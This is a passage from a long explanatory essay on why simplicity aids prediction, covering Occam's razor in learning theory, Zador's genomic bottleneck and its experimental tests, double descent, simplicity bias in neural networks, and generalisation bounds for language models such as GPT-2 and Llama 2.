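Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that there are no most complex rules, because anyone can always write a given rule in a longer way. They also point out that the candidates must include a rule close to the true one. A researcher who starts with the shortest rules and keeps raising the length limit will eventually reach the true rule, provided the language can express it, whereas someone who picks 512 long rules must already know that a good one is among them.

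This is an advantage, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that it doesn't make short rules more likely to be true. They regard length as a convenient way to organise a search, and accept that another scale with a lowest value could be used instead. They suspect that Blumer and colleagues' remarks about Occam's razor were "decorative prose", meant to make a technical result more appealing.

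Solomonoff's prior gives shorter programs more weight, and its predictions converge on the truth for any data produced by a computable process. This seems to be a stronger argument for favouring short programs, but Sterkenburg objected in 2016 that it relies on an assumption about the world, that a computable process produces the data. The convergence also doesn't depend on the particular weights. A Bayesian who gives the true model any positive prior weight w needs at most log₂(1/w) more bits to encode the data than someone who already knew that model, however long the data go on. Some preference for short programs is unavoidable, because the weights of infinitely many programs can add up to 1 only if nearly all the long ones get very little, but this doesn't determine how much weight any particular short program gets.

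Sterkenburg's own defence of simplicity, which he calls the core argument, applies to families of rules instead of single rules. A forecaster wants the training error of every rule in the family to be close to its true error, so that the best-fitting rule is also nearly the best predictor in the family. A central theorem of learning theory is that a family can guarantee this for every source of independent cases only if its capacity is finite. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower, so anyone who wants it has a reason to choose a simple family.

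Capacity, unlike description length, doesn't depend on the language used to write the rules. But the guarantee is only relative to the other rules in the chosen family, which may all be bad. A family with a single rule has the lowest possible capacity and can't learn anything. Forecasters have to judge from what they already know how small the family can be and still contain a good rule.

Forecasters can avoid committing to one family of rules by ranking several and penalising rules from the more complex ones. Critics suspect that this reasoning is circular, since the ranking helps if the world is simple and hinders if it is not. Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. He considers 100 families, each containing the one before, with capacities from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in the 25th family, ranking roughly halves the margin of error in the guarantee.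 If the best rule is only in the last family, ranking increases the margin by about 2%. Forecasters can also tell from the results whether the ranking helped, because a poor fit, or a choice from one of the last families, is a sign that it was wrong.

This is the best of the justifications, because it gives people a reason to prefer simplicity even if they don't believe the world is simple. But it gives no reason to choose one particular ranking over another, and a ranking by length in English or in a programming language has no special standing.

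Kevin Kelly, a philosopher, defends Ockham's razor without appealing to predictive accuracy. He argues that preferring simple theories keeps a scientist on "the straightest possible path to the truth". Suppose a biologist is counting the bat species in a cave, and every species will eventually appear. A biologist who always answers with the number seen so far has to change the answer only when a new species appears. One who has seen two species and answers "three" may have to go back to two if no third appears, then return to three if one does later. Both can end with the right answer, but the second may change answers unnecessarily along the way.

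Kelly doesn't claim that the simplest theory is probably true at any given time, so his argument gives no reason to expect that theory's next prediction to be accurate. He sees this as a strength, because he thinks Occam's razor should help people find true theories and that its value shouldn't depend on noise in the data, as it does in the argument from overfitting. The statistician Cosma Shalizi similarly accepts the bounds in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* but denies that they vindicate a principle about truth. In his notes on Occam's razor, he is sympathetic to Kelly's approach but finds some of its definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling.

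### The reply from real data

Goldblum and colleagues accept the no-free-lunch theorem but argue that it doesn't matter in practice, because real data look nothing like coin tosses. To show this, they used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real data sets. As in a two-part code, they added the bits needed for a compressed version of the network to the bits needed for the labels given its predictions. For most of the tabular data sets they tried, and for two standard image data sets, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random.

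Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether very different problems share a kind of structure. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into small pictures and gave them to a network designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures had no meaningful relation, so the design should have been a handicap. The network still predicted well, and a bound based on its compressed size accounted for most of its accuracy. They conclude that networks tend towards simple solutions and that this tendency suits a wide range of real problems.

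They recommend using a flexible family of models with a mild preference for the simple ones. They fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that rose with the square of each term's power. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce, and at least as well as an unpenalised high-degree one when data were plentiful.

One objection is that people select the data sets. Webb observed that those who set up a learning task choose inputs they expect to be related to the outcome, and that most machine-learning researchers would not be troubled if their programs failed to predict a random number generator. Published data sets are therefore a poor sample of everything in the world. This weakens the evidence for a simple universe but hardly affects the advice to forecasters, who also choose problems with inputs they expect to matter.

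More seriously, the shorter of two models that fit compressible data isn't always the better one. Webb's data sets had plenty of structure to learn, and the larger trees usually predicted better. Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that some preference for simplicity helps on real problems, but not that one should always choose the shortest description. Dubova and colleagues argue that simplifying a model improves its predictions when the simplifying assumptions are reliable and worsens them when those assumptions are wrong.

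### A justification or a bet

Mathematics justifies part of the practice, because anyone who wants a guarantee from a limited sample has to restrict or rank the candidate rules before seeing the data. Ranking them by length in a familiar language is a further step, justified empirically by the many problems on which such rankings have worked. Expecting them to work on the next problem means reasoning from past cases to new ones, which is the kind of inference that Occam's razor was supposed to justify.

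The preference for short descriptions rests on an assumption about the world, although a well-supported one. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the question to ask is why the data people care about are so simple, and nothing in learning theory explains this.

Favouring the shorter description is riskiest when data are scarce, as they were in the contests that heuristics won. The choice of code can then determine which model is selected, so a forecaster does better to rely on knowledge of the subject, such as which cues matter and whether each raises or lowers the prediction, than on description length.

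## Zador's case against learning everything from scratch

Every learner needs an inductive bias, which is a preference among the models that fit its data. Anthony Zador argues that animals get theirs mostly from evolution. His essay *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) replies to researchers who expected a better learning algorithm to explain how children and animals manage with so little data.

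### Abilities present at birth

In supervised learning, a network adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights, until it gives the right label for each training example. Zador mentions a network that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. To get as many in her first year, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night. (Zador says every second, but a year has more than 31 million seconds.)

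Zador attributes neural networks' need for data to overfitting, and assumes that larger networks need more examples to avoid it. Double descent, in which test error falls again as networks grow very large, undercuts that assumption. But even if overfitting isn't the reason networks need so many labels, children still learn from few.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, thought that children learn mostly without labels, by finding regularities in what they see and hear. Zador accepts that this may play a part, but points out that many animals have too little time to learn this way. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice show that parents need not teach such skills. Closely related species of these mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows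 like those of their biological parents.

Natural selection should favour abilities present at birth. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they are otherwise equal, more of the first species will survive that month and breed. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

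Zador therefore sees innate structure as a scaffold that makes later learning fast. In lecture slides, he goes further and says that animal learning is no better than machine learning. On this view, animals need less data because of what they are born with.

### What a genome can hold

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome has ample room to list them all. The human genome doesn't. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. This gives

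genome: 3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

list of connections: 10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Zador rounds the genome up to 1 gigabyte and says it is at least six orders of magnitude too small. On these figures the shortfall is about 600,000-fold, slightly less than he says. An article on SciTechDaily quotes 400,000. The argument would still hold if the shortfall were much smaller.

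The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A very short rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can cover any number of neurons. Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for this limit on what animals can inherit.

The calculation shows what form the inheritance must take, but not how much of the brain's wiring is inherited, because a small genome would also be enough if experience supplied nearly all the detail. The evidence that behaviour is innate comes from the mice, colts and spiders.

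Zador then suggests that the bottleneck may act as a regulariser. The Occam bound roughly illustrates how, if we treat a genome as a rule and each ancestor's life as a test case. With 10¹⁵ independent lives, the bound limits the gap between past and future failure rates to about 0.001 for a description of 6 × 10⁹ bits. For 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, the limit is more than 1, which guarantees nothing. This is only an analogy, because lives are not independent and natural selection never tests one genome on all of them.

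He also suggests, more boldly, that rules which fit through the bottleneck are more generic and so more useful for new tasks. He notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, so evolution may have found one circuit that suits many purposes. The Occam bound doesn't support this suggestion, because it covers only new cases from the same source as the old ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether compact wiring helps with a different task.

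### Growing a large network from a small one

Zador and his colleagues published such an experiment five years later in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used small "genomic" networks to produce the weights of a larger one. In their first test, every neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits, which stand for the surface molecules that help growing nerve fibres find their targets. A genomic network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every connected pair produces all the weights in a layer.

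Training repeats three steps, 500 times in the image tests:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the genomic networks to reproduce the large network's weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the ones the genomic networks produce.

The table shows the large network's accuracy on unseen images immediately after the genomic networks produce it, and its accuracy when trained in the ordinary way. Guessing would score 10% on both tasks.

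| Task | Weights and other parameters | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

In the first row, fewer than 2,000 numbers encode nearly everything the large network needs to read digits. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so accuracy depended on the pattern of connections, not just the mix of weak and strong ones. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept almost all its skill when compressed about 3,500-fold.

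A short set of rules can therefore encode a complex ability. These ratios are far below the human brain's 600,000, and, as Shuvaev and colleagues mention, engineers can often delete 90% of an ordinary network's weights with little loss. The table also doesn't show that compression improved generalisation within a task. On new images of the same kind, the compressed networks were less accurate at birth than networks trained without the bottleneck.

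### Whether compression helped with new tasks

Shuvaev and colleagues expected the bottleneck to keep the most useful features of the wiring and so help with related tasks. They first took a network compressed on handwritten digits and trained it to recognise clothing. It learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it had to unlearn the digits first.

Next they moved from the photographs to pictures of house numbers, using a deeper, nine-layer network. Starting from random weights, it took about 20 passes through the training data to learn the new task. Starting from all nine layers of the photograph network took about one pass, whether or not the weights had been compressed through the bottleneck. Compression made a difference when they transferred only the early layers, which detect simple visual features. With the first layer alone, the network reached 50% accuracy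 after 3.2 passes if that layer was compressed and after 4.8 if it wasn't. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

They conclude that the bottleneck improves transfer on complex tasks but not on simple ones. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested only one pair of data sets of each kind and the network changed along with the task. The bottleneck also helped only when some of the layers were transferred, rather than all of them. Transferring all nine layers gave the fastest learning, and compression then saved storage but no training time.

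Shuvaev and colleagues' test with a simulated running animal is better evidence for Zador's view. Conventionally trained networks often moved forward in odd ways, such as tumbling on the head or gliding on the back, while compressed networks ran normally. When the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed network recovered within several hundred attempts and the other took much longer. Compression seems to have excluded the odd strategies, which depended on details of the original environment. However, the networks were compressed only about fivefold.

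Zador expected innate structure to make learning rapid, but on the photographs it only gave the network a head start. At any given level of accuracy, a compressed network improved no faster than one that had started at random.

A later model, from Lachi, Huang and colleagues' *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, makes the genome less exact. It sorts neurons into types. For each pair of types, the genome gives an average weight and a spread, and each individual draws its own weights at random. On digits and photographs, this model did better than the exact version at high compression and worse at low compression. Lachi and colleagues also generated 100 controllers for a simulated ant and tried them on a body with longer legs. Some coped far better than others. This kind of variety makes it more likely that some individuals in a population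 will survive a change, without necessarily making each individual good at handling it.

### Inheriting ways of learning

A genome could also pass on rules for how connections change with experience. In a Hebbian rule, the change depends on how active the two connected neurons are. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, asked whether a network with fewer such rules would adapt better to new conditions. They used simulated evolution to choose the rules for a four-legged walker, using four versions of its body, and kept a fifth version for testing.

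With a separate rule for every connection, the walker covered an average distance of 928 on its standard body. When connections had to share rules, it hardly moved, and a different optimisation method raised the distance only to 555. The shared rules failed even on bodies used in training, so the experiment shows little about generalisation. Palm and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of finding good rules while also deciding which connections should follow them.

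Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, avoided this difficulty by starting with one rule per connection and repeatedly merging similar rules. Merging reduced 12,288 rules to 384, and the resulting walker coped better with bodies it had not trained on. But an ordinary fixed-weight network trained with noisy inputs did about as well on 30 unseen bodies, so there was an easier way to get the same benefit. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) also criticises the merging method as resource-intensive and hard to scale up.

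Merging cut the number of rules 32-fold but shortened the full description only about 12-fold, because the merged description must also state which rule each connection follows. With five numbers per rule and 32 bits per number, the original rules take about 2 million bits, while the merged rules and the list of assignments take about 170,000.

Two papers from 2026 each support part of Zador's argument. In the 2024 experiment, weights improved by training fed back into the genome, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) removes this feedback. Each network in its simulation learns a task and gets a score, but its offspring inherit the weights it had before learning, with small random changes. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 passes through the data to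 learn which attributes belong to which items, compared with 1,597 for one that had not evolved.

These networks performed poorly before training. On a separate task, balancing a pole, untrained evolved networks did no better than random ones. Midler and Vazquez thus found faster learning without innate skill, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues' networks started out skilled but learned no faster. Midler and Vazquez's networks also inherited every weight, so the speed-up can't be due to a bottleneck. The journal eLife assessed their evidence as useful but incomplete.

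Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a genomic bottleneck in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their network reads a stream of 0s and 1s and must report, for example, whether the last 40 digits contain an odd number of 1s. It adds a new module of neurons each time the task gets longer, and a small network generates the connections between modules. The small network stays almost the same size as the task grows, while direct training needs a new set of weights for every module. With small modules, the generated connections also withstood random damage better. Hamidi and colleagues did not test the network on tasks it had not been trained for, so their results don't show whether compact wiring generalises.

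### Other critics of the blank slate

Several other researchers argued at about the same time that networks generalise poorly because too little is built into them. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) compared people who had practised the video game Frostbite for two hours with a network that had practised for about 924. Lake and colleagues wanted machines to start with a basic grasp of physics and of other minds, and to build new concepts by recombining old ones.

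Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that networks do well on cases that lie between their training examples and badly on cases beyond them. He proposed building in the ability to manipulate symbols, so that a rule learned for some values would apply to all. *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues, focused on changed conditions, such as kinds of image noise absent from a network's training data. They suggested using recordings of brain activity to give networks some of the brain's inductive bias.

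In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected to how researchers measure success. He argued that unlimited data or built-in knowledge can produce skill at any single task, so a score means little unless one also accounts for the data and knowledge used to achieve it. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. To test this, he made a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with only a few worked examples. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, using a very large amount of computation.

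All four wanted a stronger inductive bias, but they cared mainly about its content. Zador's distinctive claim is that the bias should be compact. A network whose built-in model of physics took many bits to describe would satisfy Lake and colleagues without passing through any bottleneck.

### Is the size of the genome really a limit?

Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human one. He takes this as a sign that a small genome is an advantage, since evolution could have given humans a larger one. But the size difference could equally mean that storage space isn't what keeps the wiring rules short.

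Most human DNA also appears to do nothing. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8% of it. This would reduce the usable genome to roughly 60 megabytes and increase the shortfall to more than 7 million-fold, so the inherited rules would have to be even more compact than Zador calculated. But with so much unused space, the genome's size can't be limiting the useful part. Mutation might be, because each additional letter that matters is another that a copying error can spoil. The rules' compactness may therefore be a by-product of how DNA gets copied, with no benefit for generalisation.

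Animals also depend on more data than they seem to. Zador says that evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for what engineers call supervised learning. A newborn colt needs little data of its own because its ancestors supplied the rest. The same is true of the bottleneck experiments, where the genomic networks go through hundreds of rounds of training before the "newborn" network is first tested. An engineer who copied evolution's method would still have to provide the data that an animal's ancestors supplied.

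The comparison still partly favours animals, because evolution can't pass on the data itself. Each newborn inherits at most 0.75 gigabytes in its genome, however many lives evolution drew on. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) therefore describes evolution as lossy compression, in which the genome keeps the regularities in ancestral experience and loses the details.

### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, draw the opposite lesson from evolution. Natural selection finds what works without a model of why it works, and they think brains and large neural networks learn in much the same way. A cubic millimetre of cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections. With so many, a brain can fit its observations closely and handle a new case by comparing it with similar old ones, so it doesn't need to discover the short rule behind the observations.

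Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with a network of about 180,000 weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the sine formula did, but failed outside it, where the formula would still have worked. They then changed the data to follow an irregular curve outside that range, so the sine formula failed there too. The same network, trained on 30,000 points from the whole range, predicted new points well throughout.

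A short rule is the better choice if it holds everywhere and the data cover only a small region. When no short rule holds, a flexible model with wide coverage does better. Hasson and colleagues believe that most natural tasks have no such rule. Faces, for example, vary in many ways at once, and no simple formula describes them.

Hasson and colleagues accept that learning needs constraints. Their requirements for direct fit include a structured world, dense and wide sampling, a model with enough dimensions, the right goal and effective regularisation. They disagree with Zador about where most of the useful structure comes from, and the amount of training data matters to that question. Their example of near-perfect face recognition is a network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, while a person knows about 5,000 faces. They predict that a network trained on a few million images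 of 5,000 people would perform more like a human. If the prediction held, people would need no special inherited rules for faces beyond those that any such network has. If the network did much worse than people, Zador's explanation would gain support.

Newborn animals are a harder case for direct fit. A mouse that was raised by another species but digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig has had no chance to sample such burrows. Hasson and colleagues can say that evolution did the sampling, but the result had to fit into a genome, so their account also needs compact rules for what the genome encodes.

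### What networks could not do in 2019

Zador wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. This is no longer true of language and reasoning. As of late 2026, language models hold long conversations, write working software and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open. Zador also doubted that enlarging the existing methods would match even simple animals, and thought that only a machine structured like a brain could do what people do. Much of the progress in language models came from more data and computing power, and their design has little in common with a brain's.

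Zador's examples of physical skill were building a nest, stalking prey and loading a dishwasher. In September 2025 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, controlled by a network trained on demonstrations. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. After training in about 100 different places, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. In October 2025 the company 1X began selling a household robot, which human operators could guide remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

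Robots can now load a dishwasher, one of the tasks Zador said machines couldn't do, although doing so in a demonstration is easier than doing it reliably in any kitchen. They learned from large collections of human demonstrations and, in the case of π0.5, also from web text and images. Their success therefore refutes Zador's doubts about what trained networks could achieve, but not his claim that animals achieve it with far less individual experience.

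### Does the data gap remain?

Language allows the most direct comparison, because researchers can count words. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the models had at least 100,000 times as much language to learn from.

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has asked researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track, and has tested the models on grammar and sentence comprehension. In the first round, the winning entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Much of the gap between small-data and large-data models on these tests was therefore due to training methods rather than a need for trillions of words. But the tests cover only part of what a large model or a teenager can do, and they leave out most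 factual knowledge.

Children hear most sentences once, but many of the small models were trained on the same text dozens or hundreds of times. In the second round, in 2024, models that used more computation tended to score higher. For 2025 the organisers limited entries to ten passes, so a model in the main track could process at most a billion words. Children can also see what people are talking about and ask questions. The 2024 round had a track for text and images, but no entry in it beat the organisers' own baseline models.

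The gap for grammar is now much smaller than it looked in 2019, but it is still large for everything else that people learn from a modest amount of experience. Better network designs produced much of the improvement in BabyLM, while attempts to order the training text from simple to difficult, as in childhood, mostly failed in the first round. This fits Zador's view that the structure a learner starts with can replace data. But engineers found the successful designs by trial and error, without having to compress them through a bottleneck.

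## The case that large networks are simple where it counts

Zador proposed forcing networks to be compact. Other researchers hold that large networks already are, because what they learn can be described in far fewer bits than a full list of their weights would take. These researchers have to explain an experiment that seemed to show the opposite.

### Networks that can memorise anything

Shuvaev and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of its training photographs with random ones and trained standard networks on them, using the same settings as for the true labels. The networks still learned every label. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a network trained this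 way is wrong on 90% of new photographs, which is no better than guessing. Yet networks of the same design generalise well when trained on the true labels.

Random labels have no pattern to exploit, so a network that reproduces them for all 50,000 training photographs must have stored about 166,000 bits. A network design that can do this can fit practically any labelling of its training data, so Sterkenburg's argument from capacity gives no useful guarantee for that design, even when it is trained on real labels.

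In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent. As they enlarged a model, its test error first fell and then rose, in a U-shaped curve like the one for London's temperatures. The error peaked at about the size where the model could just fit the training data exactly, then fell again as they enlarged the model further.

### Double descent with two houses

A small regression can show the same pattern. Suppose two houses sold for $200,000 and $400,000, and up to six appraisers had estimated both prices beforehand. Each estimate equals the sale price plus an independent error, typically of about $100,000. The invented estimates below are in units of $100,000.

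| Appraiser | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House that sold for 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| House that sold for 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The model predicts a price by giving each appraiser a weight and adding up the weighted estimates. With one appraiser, no weight fits both prices, and least squares gives 0.88. With two appraisers, only one pair of weights fits both prices exactly, and it is −2 and 4. With three or more, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, so something has to select one of them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, arrives at the set with the smallest sum of squares if it starts from zero. This is the minimum-norm solution:

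w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

X has a row for each house and a column for each appraiser, and y lists the two prices. For a new house with true price p, and appraisers whose errors have standard deviation s, the expected squared error is

(sum of weights − 1)² p² + s² × (sum of squared weights)

The first term is the error that would remain if every appraiser were exactly right. The second comes from the appraisers' own errors, and large weights magnify it. The table gives the square root of the total for a new house worth $300,000.

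| Appraisers used | Sum of squared weights | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $300,000 |
| 1 | 0.77 | $95,000 |
| 2 | 20 | $539,000 |
| 3 | 0.33 | $57,000 |
| 6 | 0.17 | $42,000 |

The error falls, rises and falls again. With two appraisers, the model has to use extreme weights because no others reproduce both prices. Adding a third appraiser lets the model fit the same prices with small weights. The peak is especially high here because the first two appraisers' estimates are nearly proportional, but extreme weights are most common when the number of weights equals the number of cases.

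The weights on the six appraisers all lie between 0.12 and 0.21, so the largest model comes close to tallying, which here means taking a plain average of the estimates. A plain average would have a typical error of $41,000.

The improvement depends on the extra features being informative. If the later appraisers had written down random numbers centred on zero, adding more appraisers would still have shrunk the weights, but it would also have shrunk the predictions towards zero.

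### Flexible models that favour simple solutions

The appraiser example is based on a linear model in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, where each feature is the outcome plus random noise. Wilson uses the model to argue that double descent isn't peculiar to deep learning. He traces double descent to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, and notes that Belkin's team itself found it in random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees.

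He makes the same argument about memorisation. A polynomial of degree 150, with higher powers penalised more heavily, fits a sensible curve to orderly data but can also fit every point of pure noise. A Gaussian process, an older method that predicts new cases from their similarity to known ones, reproduces the result of a version of the CIFAR-10 experiment in which only some labels are wrong. It fits all the training labels, and its accuracy on new photographs declines gradually as more labels are altered.

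Large networks combine great flexibility with a soft inductive bias towards simple solutions. Wilson prefers a soft bias to a hard limit on the solutions a model can reach, because the limit may be wrong. In one of his examples, networks with a mild bias towards rotational symmetry predicted the properties of molecules as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better on data that were only roughly symmetrical.

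On this view, theorists went wrong by measuring what a whole family of models could fit. The Occam bound depends on the description length of the one model that training selects, so a network with millions of weights can have a good guarantee if it compresses well. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used such a bound to show, with 95% confidence, that a network's error on CIFAR-10 was below 16.6%. They also found that during the second descent, larger networks fitted the training data about as well as smaller ones but could be more compressible.

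It is less clear why larger networks should compress better. Wilson's explanation starts from flat solutions, in which the weights can change noticeably without making the fit worse. Such weights can be stored in fewer bits because they need fewer digits. As a network grows, flat solutions take up a larger share of all the settings that fit, so training is more likely to find one. He supports this with an experiment in which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues guessed weights at random until a network fitted its training data. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

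Wilson still calls the matter an open question. He also concedes that people can construct flat solutions that generalise no better than sharp ones, and that flatness depends on how one writes down the weights. The second point is a version of the objection that description length depends on the language used.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

If a preference for simple solutions explains generalisation, weakening that preference should make predictions worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using rules with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸, compared with 256 for the box with the lamp.

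To measure a rule's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string of 0s and 1s and applied a formula related to the one behind common file-compression programs. Repetitive strings score lower than irregular ones. They then set a ten-layer network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. These frequencies show which rules the network is most likely to compute before it has been trained on any data.

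They could change this preference by drawing the weights from a narrower or wider bell curve. A narrow curve puts the network in an "ordered" regime, while a wide one makes it "chaotic", meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

In the ordered network, the probability of a rule with complexity K was roughly proportional to 2^(−K), as in Solomonoff's prior. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two trends cancel:

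2^K rules × 2^(−K) probability each ≈ the same total for every K

Simple rules are rare, but each is so much more probable that, as a group, they come up about as often as complex ones. If a rule's probability fell more slowly with its complexity K, as 2^(−K/2), rules with complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times more probable than rules with complexity 20.

Something like this happened in the chaotic network. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average rule, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex rules.

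They trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any given set of 64 training answers, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. When the true rule was simple, the chaotic network made far more errors than the ordered one. It typically learned a rule more complex than the true one, while the ordered network learned a simpler one. The gap narrowed as the true rule became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex rules.

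In another test, they discarded every solution above a set complexity limit. The learner that chose at random made more errors as they raised the limit beyond the complexity of the true rule. The ordered network's error hardly changed because the network rarely chose complex rules anyway, as one would expect from a soft inductive bias.

This is better evidence than finding that successful networks happen to be simple, because the researchers changed the preference and observed the effect. But widening the spread of the weights also makes a network more sensitive to small changes in its input, so the experiment can't show whether the ordered network did better because its rules had short descriptions or because they gave similar answers to similar inputs.

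Rules with seven inputs are also very different from photographs or language. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), includes tests on 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Again, networks generalised worse as they became more chaotic, and on the digits their advantage from simplicity shrank when some training labels were wrong. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the authors argue from the similarity between the two sets of results. They regard simplicity as one of many inductive biases and don't think it explains most of the recent progress in language models.

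### Counting the bits in a language model

Researchers have applied the Occam bound directly to language models. They compress a model, count its bits and calculate how far its error on new text could exceed its error on the training text. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces such bounds for neural networks to work published in 2018 and 2019, mostly on much smaller models.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, measured in bits per token, is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. The bound needs a maximum possible loss, but the loss can be enormous if the model gives the actual token a tiny probability. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solves this by reserving a small share of the probability in every prediction and dividing it equally among all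 possible tokens. If the share is 1% and there are 50,000 possible tokens, no token's loss can exceed about 22 bits.

Successive words depend on each other, so the researchers counted each document as one case. That left so few cases that they had to compress the model heavily. They initialised GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, at random and trained only a small set of numbers that determined every change to those weights.

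| Model | Guaranteed loss, in bits per token | Measured loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, heavily compressed | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| GPT-2, ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The compressed model was the first language model guaranteed to do better than guessing. But it often wrote ungrammatical text and was far worse than the ordinary model, whose guarantee was no better than guessing.

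*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) narrowed this gap by counting tokens instead of documents. Its bound allows each token to depend on those before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, much less compression was needed, and it was enough to store each weight of a finished model less precisely. The table gives the paper's guarantees for Meta's Llama 2 models at about 2 bits per weight.

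| Model | Guaranteed loss, in bits per token | Guaranteed error in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

We can roughly check the last column with the earlier formula. Seven billion weights at 2 bits each take 14 billion bits, so the gap between training error and true error is at most

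√(14 × 10⁹ × 0.693 / (2 × 1.2 × 10¹²)) ≈ 0.06

For the largest model, the same calculation gives about 0.20. That model fits the text better, but with the amount of text fixed, its extra weights add more to the total than the better fit removes.

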